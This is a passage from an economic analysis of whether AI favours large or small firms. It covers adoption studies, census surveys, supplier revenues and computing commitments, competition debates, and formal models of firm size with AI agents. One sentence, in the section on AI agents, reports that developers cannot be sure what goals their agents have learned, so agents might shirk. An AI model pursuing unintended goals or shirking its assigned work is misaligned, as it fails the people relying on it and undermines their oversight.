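Babina and colleagues found that companies had not been growing unusually fast before they hired AI staff, and that their sales pulled ahead two to three years afterwards. Hiring up to 2015 also predicted growth between 2015 and 2020. This makes it unlikely that companies hired AI staff just because sales were already growing fast, but they may still have hired them as part of a planned expansion. A bank that intends to open a new business in three years may recruit data scientists now, and its sales will rise when the business opens even if the data scientists contribute little.

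Babina and colleagues also used companies' ties to universities to check whether AI caused growth. AI specialists were scarce after about 2012, when companies became interested in AI, and a company that already recruited from universities strong in AI research could find them more easily. The researchers identified the universities with the most AI researchers between 2005 and 2009, then calculated what share of each company's scientists and engineers in 2010 had graduated from one. Few companies outside the technology sector could have built these ties in order to hire AI staff, because hardly anyone was hiring them yet. If companies with closer ties later added more AI staff and grew faster, AI is a plausible cause of that growth.

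That is what happened. By this method, a one-standard-deviation rise in AI staff increased sales by 32%, employment by 33% and market value by 36%. These estimates are higher than the simple ones, but imprecise enough that the difference could be due to chance. Companies with close ties to these universities had not grown faster before 2010. The researchers also controlled for ties to the ten top-ranked universities and to those strong in computer science generally.

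The method works only if the universities affected growth solely through AI. But their graduates may also have brought other useful skills, or the companies that hired them may have been in places that were doing well. Location seems to matter, because the estimate for sales fell from 47% to 32% when the researchers allowed for differences between states. The main university estimates support the claim that AI helped companies grow, but they combine companies of all sizes, so they don't show whether it helped large ones more.

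### AI and concentration before ChatGPT

If AI helps large companies more, concentration should rise in the industries that invest most in it. Babina and colleagues compared 275 industries and found that it did, but only slightly. Where the share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more, the Herfindahl index of concentration rose by about 120 points more and the largest company's share of sales rose by 1.4 percentage points more. Both results are only marginally significant and cover only listed companies, but census data from 2012 to 2017, which include private companies, showed a larger rise in concentration.

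Sales by listed companies grew about 17% more in the industries that invested more in AI, so the companies that used AI were probably not just taking customers from their listed rivals. The Chinese study by Lu, Phillips and Yang also linked AI to concentration, but its measure of AI was much cruder.

### Counting AI products instead

*AI and Productivity* (Acharya, Shao and Xu, March 2026) counts AI products instead of AI staff. It uses a database of the technology that American companies had installed, and dates a company's adoption of AI from the first AI product at any of its sites. The products include both free tools such as TensorFlow and the machine-learning services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out through the cloud. The study therefore covers some rented AI, but its data end in 2021, before ChatGPT.

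The sample contains 2,600 listed companies that had filed at least one patent, 518 of which adopted AI. Three years after adoption, the adopters were filing about 19% more patents than they would have if their filings had changed as other companies' did. The difference appeared only after they adopted AI.

Acharya and colleagues found no significant difference between large and small companies in the number of patents, although they had expected large companies to benefit more. They found only weak evidence that large companies' patents gained more citations from later patents. Companies with easier access to money did not gain more either.

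This is weaker evidence against an advantage for large firms than it seems. A company counted as large if its assets were at least the average for its industry, and a few giants can greatly raise that average. If nine companies have assets of $1 billion each and one has $91 billion, the average is $10 billion and only the giant counts as large. Many companies in the "small" group were probably medium-sized. Patents also don't measure sales. Large and small companies could both file 19% more patents while the large ones earned more from each new product, as drug companies with more marketing support did.

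The study also found that companies with a single line of business improved more on several measures, including the originality of their patents, than companies with several. Acharya and colleagues had expected companies with several lines of business to gain most, because they collect a wider range of data. They suggest that single-business companies have more consistent data and know their field better. This bears on the theory that data gives large companies their advantage because, if the explanation is right, a small company with good records of one kind of work could benefit as much from AI as a conglomerate.

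The two studies also disagree about how companies changed. Babina and colleagues found that companies with more AI staff hired more people but did not become more productive. Acharya and colleagues found that adopters became about 9% more productive without hiring more people overall. The samples differ, since one excludes technology companies and the other excludes finance and companies without patents. The studies also measure AI adoption differently. A company building up an AI department is probably expanding, while one that installs a product may only be improving how it already works. Installing a product is closer to how most firms use AI today, but one study is not enough to conclude that rented AI favours large companies less.

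### Which firms use AI now

The US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of American businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. From December 2025 to May 2026, 17% to 20% said they had, according to the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 37% among firms with at least 250 employees and less than 20% among those with four or fewer. It also varied by sector, from about 14% in retail to 40% in information, which includes software and publishing.

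Small firms show no sign yet of catching up. Over those months, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*, which uses the same survey, shows that by August about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest used AI.

Earlier figures are hard to compare with these because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask about AI "in producing goods or services" and now asks about any business function, including marketing and accounting. The share of firms expecting to use AI within six months rose from about 9% at the beginning of 2025 to over 20% a year later, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), but some of that increase comes from the new wording.

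Large firms' lead in using AI is smaller than their lead in using the cloud a decade ago. In France in 2017, the largest fifth of firms were five times as likely as the smallest fifth to pay for cloud services. The largest American firms are only about twice as likely as the smallest to use AI. The French and American figures group firms by size differently, but the smaller gap is consistent with rented AI being easy for small firms to start using.

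Surveys that ask whether a firm uses AI also tend to exaggerate large firms' lead, because large firms have more people who might use it. Suppose every worker has a 5% chance of using AI, whatever the size of their firm. About 19% of four-person firms would then have at least one user, compared with practically every firm with 250 employees. Surveys of workers avoid this problem. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, up from 33% in August 2024. That is far above the share of firms that report using AI, partly because most firms are tiny and most people work for larger ones.

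*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that 18% of firms use AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. It also finds that workers sometimes use AI at firms that have not formally adopted it. For example, all three employees of a small firm may use a chatbot even though the owner never decided to adopt AI.

How much firms use AI may matter more than whether they use it. Among firms using AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Firms that used it more widely tended to perform better commercially. AI could have caused this, or well-run firms could be quicker to try new tools. Babina and colleagues faced the same problem. If wide use does improve performance, large firms may still have an advantage with rented AI, because they can pay staff to connect it to their records and train people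 to use it.

### Little effect on profits so far

If AI were already helping large companies pull ahead, the effect might appear in their profits. In surveys, most companies report that AI has had no effect on their profits, but managers may not know whether it has. A company can count the hours that a chatbot saved without knowing whether its staff used that time to earn the company more money.

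Company accounts are more objective. In October 2026, the investment firm Apollo compared seven technology giants with the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* concluded that AI had brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech". Revenue per employee and profit margins had risen at the seven but not at the 493, according to EconoTimes' *Slok Says AI Token Costs Are Pressuring Margins at Some U.S. Companies* (2026). Radar Digital's *Apollo economist questions AI's financial return in companies* (2026) reported that the seven kept nearly 30% of their revenue as profit and the others about 10%.

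This comparison is mostly between companies that supply AI, or the computing it needs, and companies that buy it. It provides little evidence about how large adopters fare relative to small ones, because the 493 are among the largest companies in the country. Apollo's *still waiting for ai to trickle down* (June 2026) included smaller listed companies and found that their revenue per employee was falling. But it noted that rising interest rates were hurting financially weaker companies, so the decline may be unrelated to AI.

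The claim of "zero payoff" is also stronger than the figures support. Suppose two competing shops each charge $100 for something that costs them $90. If AI cuts the cost to $85 and both shops lower their price to $95 to keep their customers, the customers get the whole $5 saving and each shop's profit margin rises only from 10% to 10.5%. Margins would rise noticeably only if some companies could cut costs in ways that their competitors could not copy. Flat margins are therefore at least as consistent with a useful technology that anyone can rent as with one that does not work.

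*The Buyers of AI Are Still Waiting for the Payoff* (Slok, 2026) reports that margins in health care have halved since 2015. Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, presents this as a sign that AI has not helped, but most of those years came before ChatGPT, and other things also affect margins. To measure AI's effect on profits, he would need to know what margins would have been without it.

Some economists expect a new technology to make companies look less productive at first, because they spend money on training and reorganisation before they see the benefits, and their accounts do not count that spending as investment. Babina and colleagues looked for a delayed productivity gain from the earlier kind of AI and found none by 2018, so this explanation needs separate evidence for generative AI.

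### How to test whether generative AI favours large firms

The methods that worked for the earlier kind of AI are harder to use now. Firms' ties to universities strong in AI helped researchers isolate the effect of AI because specialists were scarce, but a firm does not need specialists to buy an AI subscription. Researchers also cannot easily compare early adopters with firms that had no access, because ChatGPT became available to almost every American firm on the same day. Firms that did not use it chose not to, and they probably differ from adopters in ways that affect growth.

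An experiment would solve this problem. Researchers could offer free AI tools and training to a randomly chosen half of a large group of firms, then compare the two halves a few years later. Some firms in the other half would buy AI anyway, but fewer than would use it in the half that got the offer. Because the choice would not depend on which firms were about to grow, any difference in growth would have to come from the offer. To answer the question about size, the experiment would need many firms of each size and would have to count those that closed. Small firms would be easy to find, but large ones are few, and their managers are unlikely to leave the use of AI to chance for several years.

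Experiments inside a large firm answer a narrower question. Acharya and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and others in which an AI assistant made customer-support staff more productive, especially the less skilled, by passing on what the best staff did. A large firm has more good staff for an assistant to learn from, which could give it an advantage. But a small firm might gain just as much if it could rent an assistant that had already learned from another firm's staff. An experiment in one firm cannot show which effect is larger.

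Even a perfect comparison between firms can mislead if they compete with one another. Suppose two rivals each sell $100 million a year, and the one that adopts AI takes $10 million of sales from the other. It then sells 22% more than its rival ($110 million against $90 million), but their total sales have not changed. Acharya and colleagues found some evidence of this, since companies that did not adopt AI became less productive. Concentration rises if large adopters take customers from small firms, and falls if the reverse happens.

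Finally, generative AI could make it easier to start a small business. If one person can do the work of several, more people may set up on their own, even if no existing small firm grows. Studies of listed companies would miss these new businesses, and the Census Bureau's survey leaves out businesses with no employees. Lu and colleagues counted new firms in China, but their data end before generative AI.

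## Who has gained so far among the companies that supply AI

The companies that supply AI are few enough to study one at a time, and the largest publish their accounts. They work in four layers. Chip makers sell processors, mostly to cloud providers, which rent computing power to the companies that develop AI models. Application companies build products on the models, such as a tool that drafts contracts for lawyers. One firm can work in several layers. Google, for example, designs chips, rents out computing power, develops the Gemini models and uses them in its search engine.

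The table compares five suppliers' total revenue, in billions of dollars, in the last quarter before ChatGPT's release with that in their latest reported quarter in late 2026. The latest figure for Nvidia comes from Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Those for Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent, come from Caijing's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). Anthropic's comes from Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), and OpenAI's from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

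| Company | Main business in 2022 | Late 2022 | Late 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips for games and data centres | 5.9 | 115.8 | 109.9 |
| Alphabet | Search advertising | 69.1 | 127.6 | 58.5 |
| Microsoft | Business software and cloud services | 50.1 | 92.3 | 42.2 |
| Anthropic | Research, no sales yet | 0 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| OpenAI | Research, with small sales | under 0.1 | about 10 | about 10 |

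The two new companies grew from almost nothing, but each of the established ones added more than twice as much revenue as Anthropic did. AI did not cause all of that growth. Alphabet's quarterly revenue rose by 85% over these four years, but it had doubled over the previous four. Microsoft's rose by 84%, compared with 72% over the previous four, and only Nvidia's clearly departed from its earlier trend.

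The figures also count some money more than once. If a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Google $50 of that for computing power, the two suppliers together report $150 of revenue from the law firm's $100.

### Chips and cloud computing

In 2022 Nvidia was a large company, but Intel was larger. Nvidia sold $3.8 billion of data-centre products in the last quarter before ChatGPT, while Intel, whose processors ran most servers, had total revenue of $15.3 billion. Training an AI model requires doing an enormous number of simple calculations at once, which Nvidia's graphics chips do well. Researchers had already been training models on these chips for about a decade, using programming tools that Nvidia supplied. By late 2026 data centres brought in about 93% of Nvidia's revenue, and it made a profit of $65.3 billion in one quarter. Intel's yearly revenue fell from $63 billion in 2022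 to $53 billion in 2024.

Nvidia, the company that has gained the most revenue from AI, was already worth more than $300 billion when ChatGPT came out. It counts as an incumbent if the market is AI chips, and as a large entrant if the market is the main processors in data centres. Its existing skills suited the new technology and Intel's mostly did not, so Tushman and Anderson's distinction between shifts that build on a firm's skills and shifts that make them obsolete explains the result better than size does.

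Nvidia's most serious challengers are also large companies. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. Anthropic has agreed to take five gigawatts of computing capacity based on chips from Google and its partner Broadcom, and up to five more from Amazon, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor.

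Amazon, Microsoft and Google were the top three cloud providers in 2022, in that order, and still are. Amazon's quarterly cloud sales have more than doubled since then.

### Models

In the 2010s, Google would have looked like the clear technological leader in AI, as Asoni, Farronato and colleagues point out in *Contested Ground* (2025). It owned the AI laboratory DeepMind, and its researchers had helped to invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google had also built a chatbot, LaMDA, but opened it only to limited testing, and OpenAI reached the public first with ChatGPT. Google's delay resembles that of the incumbents in disk drives. But its managers also worried that a chatbot's false answers would damage the company's reputation, so the delay may have had more in common with IBM's problems than with cannibalisation.

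OpenAI soon lost its lead. Asoni and colleagues show that by autumn 2024 several companies had matched or beaten its GPT-4 model on a widely used test of general knowledge. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's Gemini 4 is also among the strongest public models.

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It began selling its Claude models in 2023, and its revenue grew from $41 million that year to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. These figures come from the document that American companies must publish before selling shares to the public, as reported in Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, when OpenAI had revenue of nearly $7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion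 (The Next Web's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*).

Part of the gap between the two companies comes from how they count revenue. When customers buy a model through a partner, such as a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full sale as revenue and OpenAI does not. In September 2026 news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) that this figure had been raised to match Anthropic's method, and that OpenAI's own method gave about $50 billion. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion would therefore have been about $14 billion by Anthropic's method, compared with Anthropic's $17 billion.

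Their order could easily change again. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company struggled relative to OpenAI during those months, partly because users disliked several of its models and were impressed by Astra.

Large technology companies mostly build their AI models into other products, so their accounts do not show how much the models earn. Google, for example, shows AI answers beside advertisements. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that Meta would start charging businesses for an AI agent in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, according to R&D World. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, became part of his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, so it is both a recent start-up and a division of a large firm from another industry. A ranking by revenue from selling models makes OpenAI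 and Anthropic look more dominant than they are, but both are clearly successful entrants in a market where Google started ahead.

### Applications

Start-ups took about 63% of the revenue from AI applications in 2025, up from 36% a year earlier, according to *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive* (Jones, 2026). Jones does not name the source, but both figures match those in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. Menlo did that research itself and is a major investor in Anthropic as well as in application start-ups. Like Andreessen Horowitz with cloud software, it therefore benefits if customers and other investors believe that start-ups are winning.

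If the figures are right, incumbents' share fell from 64% to 37%. Their revenue still rose if the whole market grew by more than 73%, which is likely given how fast it was growing. Incumbents also had a head start in at least one important application, AI coding assistants. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub began selling Copilot in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release.

An application company can also have high revenue and little profit, because it has to pay for the models its customers use. GitHub changed Copilot from a flat monthly fee to a charge per token, a fragment of text that is usually shorter than a word. Some users then expected their monthly bill to rise from $29 to nearly $750. Heavy users had evidently cost far more to serve than light users who paid the same flat fee. A start-up that charges a flat fee could gain customers quickly but lose money on those who use its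 product most.

Start-ups may also need an incumbent's permission to reach customers. Battelle Media's *The Rhymes of Tech History*, an opinion piece, accuses Apple of closing its app store to AI start-ups. It also says Microsoft and the software company Palantir are warning customers away from frontier models, the most capable available. Such warnings are much weaker than the contracts Microsoft used against Netscape in the 1990s, which forbade PC makers to remove Internet Explorer.

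### How much of Anthropic's revenue goes to its suppliers

Anthropic's filings can be used to estimate how much of a model company's revenue goes to larger firms. The table shows Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in 2026. The first-quarter cost is the half-year total of $8.9 billion, from Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), minus the second-quarter cost.

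| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue ($ billion) | Computing ($ billion) | Computing as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.7 | about 3.4 | about 70% |
| Second | 11.6 | 5.5 | 48% |
| Third | 17.0 | 9.9 | 58% |

At the beginning of 2025, Anthropic spent two and a half times as much on computing as it earned. Computing costs rose again as a share of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, mainly because Anthropic rented $5.0 billion of computing power at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026).

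Anthropic uses most of this computing power to develop future models rather than to serve customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of the year. About $15 of every $100 of revenue therefore went to running Claude for customers, and about $40 went to developing future models. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, but that is more than the entire computing bill and probably includes other research costs, such as salaries. Anthropic could become very profitable for a while by cutting its research, but its models would fall behind and customers could leave.

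Some of Anthropic's spending goes to smaller cloud companies, such as Nscale and Lambda. By October 2026 Anthropic had promised its main cloud suppliers at least $475 billion in future payments, of which at least $389.9 billion, or 82%, was for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceX. If it divided its third-quarter spending, which was 58% of revenue, in the same way, those four companies received about 48% of its revenue. This estimate is rough because Anthropic may divide its future payments differently from its current spending. It also leaves out any commission that Amazon and Google keep when they sell Claude to their own customers. The four companies spend some of the money on chips from Nvidia.

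OpenAI relied much more on investors. Its revenue and operating loss imply total costs of about $19 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and revenue from customers covered only a little over a third of that.

### Commitments of $895 billion

By November 2026 Anthropic had agreed to about $895.4 billion of future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that about half is due by the end of 2030 and almost all the rest between 2031 and 2045. About $213.8 billion is under agreements that Anthropic can cancel or that take effect only under certain conditions. Some of the other contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity.

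Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months from the end of September 2026. A year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would be $67.8 billion, so if sales stopped growing, these payments would exceed its revenue even before it paid its staff. It could cover the shortfall for a time, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit. Mowshowitz notes that it had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion in the middle of the year, so it had used only about $10 billion of investors' money. Its commitments are therefore a better guide than its past spending to what competing with the leading AI companies now requires.

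Anthropic's customers have promised much less in return. In June 2026 they had contracts for about $10.8 billion of future services, and many could reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Futurum Group reads Anthropic's long list of large business customers as a sign that they are reluctant to leave. They have stayed so far, and existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But demand was booming at the time, so this is weak evidence of what they would do if a rival offered a similar model for half the price.

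Forlini reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. That should reduce its dependence on cloud providers but not on chip makers. It is also a sign of the company's growth, because few start-ups have ever been able to order infrastructure on this scale.

### Suppliers as shareholders

The large companies own stakes in the firms they supply. Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $74 billion on paper in April 2026, according to Fortune (2026), based on a $380 billion valuation of Anthropic that later rose to $965 billion. In one quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded more income from the rising value of its Anthropic stake than from its entire advertising business. Google is also a shareholder, and both companies resell Anthropic's Claude models through their cloud services.

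A supplier that is also an investor can make demand look stronger than it is. Suppose Amazon invests $5 billion in a start-up, which spends all of it on Amazon's cloud. Amazon reports $5 billion of cloud revenue, but no outside customer has paid anything. Such investment may explain much of Anthropic's spending early on, when its computing cost more than it earned. It explains less now that customers' payments cover its computing bill.

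As shareholders, Amazon and Google would profit from Anthropic's success, but they could not direct the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners mainly hold non-voting shares. The founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the directors. Facebook, by contrast, gained control of WhatsApp when it bought the company.

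Microsoft has spent more than $100 billion on its alliance with OpenAI, counting operating costs. It also supplies computing power to Anthropic, pays to use Anthropic's models and develops its own. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, has called Anthropic "extremely expensive" and wants to eventually stop paying it.

### The case that competition is working

CCIA's *Generative AI* (2026), a study of the market up to October 2026, concludes that the evidence is consistent with effective competition and that regulators should watch the industry rather than impose broad rules early. The consultancy RBB Economics wrote it for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body that has an obvious interest in the conclusion because its members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, which would have to obey any new rules. An earlier RBB study for CCIA, *New Economic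 Report Finds Dynamic Competition Across the GenAI Stack in APAC* (2026), reached a similar conclusion about Asia and the Pacific.

The study's evidence is worth considering regardless of who funded it. The leader in one coding ranking changed 13 times in 22 months. In 2025, 28 firms released more than 90 models. The price of a million tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 fell from about $20 to $0.40 in roughly three years. Of the companies that use AI models, 78% use at least two model families, so they can compare suppliers and move work between them.

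Asoni and colleagues see structural reasons to expect competition in AI to last. They argue that a few companies came to dominate the web through network effects, user data and free services, which newcomers could not undercut. These advantages are weaker in AI, they say, because a chatbot is about as useful whether or not a person's friends use it, conversations are harder than search clicks to turn into automatic improvements, and the best models cost money to use. They warn that this could change if AI products begin to rely more on customers' own data. One of the four economists advises Anthropic, and the other three have advised technology firms, including Microsoft on its partnership with OpenAI.

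New companies can still raise money. Former OpenAI executives Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever each founded a start-up that investors soon valued in the billions. Former employees of established firms also founded several of the entrants in the disk-drive industry.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The thirteen changes of leader could all have been between two or three companies, in which case the market would still be concentrated even though the lead was insecure. On one service that gives programmers access to many models, the three largest American developers' share of use fell from about 72% to 29% in the year to June 2026. But Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $787 million to $11.6 billion over about the same period, so the service is a poor guide to the wider market. Cheap models probably account for a much larger share of use than of revenue, and large customers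 often buy directly from the developer.

Falling prices do not prove that a market is competitive either. The monopolist in the example based on Arrow's model also cut its price when its costs fell, though only by half as much. Anthropic's accounts are stronger evidence of competition. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million in the third quarter, even though computing took a larger share of its revenue than before. A company without serious rivals would have had less reason to cut prices under those conditions. Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026) describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as increasingly caught in a price war with Chinese developers.

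### The case that large firms control the inputs

The economist Brad DeLong expected AI to bring users large benefits but not to replace the leading technology companies. Charles Ferguson argued in 2025 that AI threatened the core businesses of Google, Microsoft and Apple. DeLong replied in *Monopoly Profits, AI Arms Races* that the idea of new Googles and Facebooks arising from such disruption was "highly likely to be pure mirage". At the time Anthropic was earning less than $1 billion a quarter. Investors have since valued it at nearly $1 trillion, so a new giant has arisen. But the old ones' revenue has continued to grow, and DeLong has so far been right that AI would not displace them.

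A company that sells computing power can lose its lead in models and still profit from whichever company takes it. If Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, it buys more computing power from Amazon and Google, and a start-up that overtakes Anthropic will probably do the same. The leading model company can therefore change while the companies that supply all of them keep their power. Teece's argument about complementary assets describes this situation well, because the new firms have the invention but rely on data centres owned by the old ones.

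Several competition authorities have raised this concern. In April 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same six companies: Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It warned that firms controlling important inputs could protect themselves from competition by restricting access. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that such deals could make it harder for a developer to switch cloud providers and could give the provider access to sensitive information about the developer's technology and business.

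These were mostly warnings about what could happen, not findings that anyone had broken the law. The CMA later decided that none of those three partnerships qualified for investigation under its merger rules. Asoni and colleagues also point out that many authorities began their work in 2023, when OpenAI seemed to be pulling ahead of its competitors, and that the authorities were probably more alert because they had failed to act early against the large web companies.

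More recent assessments still focus on computing power. Küsters and Kullas (2026), in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*, call it the most significant bottleneck and say that many of the concerns they raised in 2024 have proved justified. CSET's *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that waiting too long would let the large technology companies extend their power across the industry. Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026), in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, note that each use of an AI model costs money, unlike each use of a browser. This favours companies that own their data centres or can cover losses with profits from another business. They also think a single winner is less likely in AI, because people use several AI products, whereas most kept one browser.

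### Where AI specialists go to work

Skilled staff are another input that large firms might control. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used about 535 million employment records to follow people who left AI jobs for another company between 2010 and 2022. The 10% of firms that hired the most of these people took 55.8% of them in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. In the American data for 2022, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple were the most central companies in this network of job moves.

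Past hiring also seemed to make further hiring easier. Li and colleagues' US estimates imply that a company that had attracted ten times as many AI workers as another would later attract about 11 times as many. For other workers, it would later attract about nine times as many.

But job moves outside AI were even more concentrated, and about 83% of them went to the top tenth of firms throughout the period. Small numbers may also explain some of the increase in concentration for AI jobs. In 2010 many firms that hired any AI worker probably hired only one or two, so the top tenth could not have taken a very large share.

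Leading firms were also less likely to keep their position in AI. Li and colleagues found that 73% of the American firms in the most central tenth for AI jobs in a given year were still there the next year, compared with 91% for other jobs. In Southeast Asia the figures were 32% and 80%. A small group of companies was taking more of the specialists, but its membership kept changing, much like the market shares that Davies and Geroski studied in Britain. The data end in 2022, before OpenAI and Anthropic had the money to compete for staff on this scale, so they cannot show whether the pattern continued.

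### What the two sides agree on

Both sides accept most of these facts. Asoni and colleagues are fairly optimistic about competition between models, but agree that chips and computing are more concentrated than the layers that depend on them. Küsters and Kullas are more worried, but accept that the use of efficient, openly available models has grown sharply. Few dispute that a given level of ability has become much cheaper, or that customers often use several models. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, treats easy switching and openness to new firms as conditions for AI's wider economic benefits, a view either side could endorse.

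Views differ on what the large firms will do with their position. Partnerships may simply be a sensible division of labour, in which one company provides money and data centres and the other develops the model. Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, so no single supplier can easily cut it off. But all four also develop models that compete with Claude, and each would lose less from Anthropic's failure if Anthropic's customers switched to its own model.

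Microsoft may be an early test. If it replaces Claude in its products because its own models have become good enough, Anthropic will have lost a customer through ordinary competition. If Microsoft also makes computing power harder for Anthropic to obtain, its conduct will be much closer to what the competition authorities fear. A shortage would raise prices even if every supplier wanted to sell as much as it could, so the high price of short-term computing power in 2026 is not evidence that suppliers are restricting access.

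## Models and scenarios of how AI could change firm size

Personal computers, smartphones and cloud services gave people better tools, but people still ran the companies. AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, could take over part of running a company, and no earlier technology shift shows how that would affect firm size. Formal models can help identify which facts the answer depends on, because they derive results from explicit assumptions, though they can't show that those assumptions are true.

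### If AI agents coordinate better than people

Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that one giant firm doesn't produce everything because coordinating work inside a firm has a cost, and at some size buying from outsiders becomes cheaper. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, argue that the main obstacles to a firm's growth come from human nature. People can explain only part of what they know, and most would rather not work, so somebody has to supervise them. AI agents can share information almost instantly, and developers can in principle design them not to shirk.

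A firm's agents could also learn from their work, and the firm could copy each improvement to all of them, so its costs might keep falling as it grew. If those skills carried over to other industries, it could expand there too. Hadfield and Koh offer these as possibilities for economists to study, and some of the assumptions are demanding. For the learning argument to hold, agents would have to keep improving with more data long after people would have stopped. Hadfield and Koh also point out that developers can't be sure what goals their agents have learned, so nobody can yet assume that an agent will never shirk.

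Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, turn the coordination argument into a model. All three work at Google DeepMind, and they stress that their results are not forecasts. Each worker in the model, human or AI, has some skill at the work itself (competence) and a coordination score for how well it works with others. In their main example,

output per worker = competence × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(c − 1)

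where m is the number of workers, counting both people and copies of the AI, and c is their average coordination score. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the burden of coordination, which keeps getting heavier if c is below 1. Output per worker is therefore highest at

best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1.

If c is 0.75, the best size is six. Six programmers produce 5.0 units each in one firm, compared with 3.6 each if they work alone. Twelve programmers in one firm produce only 4.8 each, so they would do better as two firms. A more skilful AI makes a given mix of workers more productive but gives the firm no reason to grow, because competence does not affect the best size. Better coordination increases the best size, to 16.5 if c rises to 0.9 and to 174 if c rises to 0.99.

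The model also puts an upper bound on firm size. Each possible mix of people and AI has a best size and a largest size it could reach before running out of suitable people. The smaller of the two is the limit for that mix, and no firm will be larger than the highest limit across all mixes. For example, if the AI scores 0.75 and human coordinators score 0.95, an all-AI firm would work best with six copies of the AI, and an all-coordinator firm with 34 people. If only two coordinators are available, the bound is about eight, for a firm that employs both coordinators and about six copies of the AI.

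While AI is still worse at coordinating than people, improving it can raise firm size by less than this formula suggests. Suppose half a firm's workers are people who score 0.9 on coordination and half are AI copies that score 0.7. The average is 0.8 and the best size is 7.75. If the AI improves to 0.75 and the mix of workers stays the same, the best size rises to 9. But the firm may replace some people with AI because the better AI is more attractive to employ. If AI copies become 60% of the workforce, the average score is only 0.81 and the best size is about 8.2. Imas and colleagues call this dampening. Once AI coordinates better than people, the same substitution raises the average score and makes firms grow faster.

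If the AI's score, c, rises above 1, the bound disappears. In a very large firm, output is roughly proportional to the number of workers raised to the power of c. At a score of 1.25, producing 32 times as much takes only 16 times as many agents, so a bigger firm always has lower costs per unit. In a large enough market, one firm ends up with nearly all the output. Small firms, including some staffed only by people, can survive in niche markets where demand is too small to justify that scale. The giant firm would not necessarily be very profitable, because the model assumes that anyone can rent the same AI at the same price and try to replace it. That assumption also makes the model of little use for studying the companies that supply the AI.

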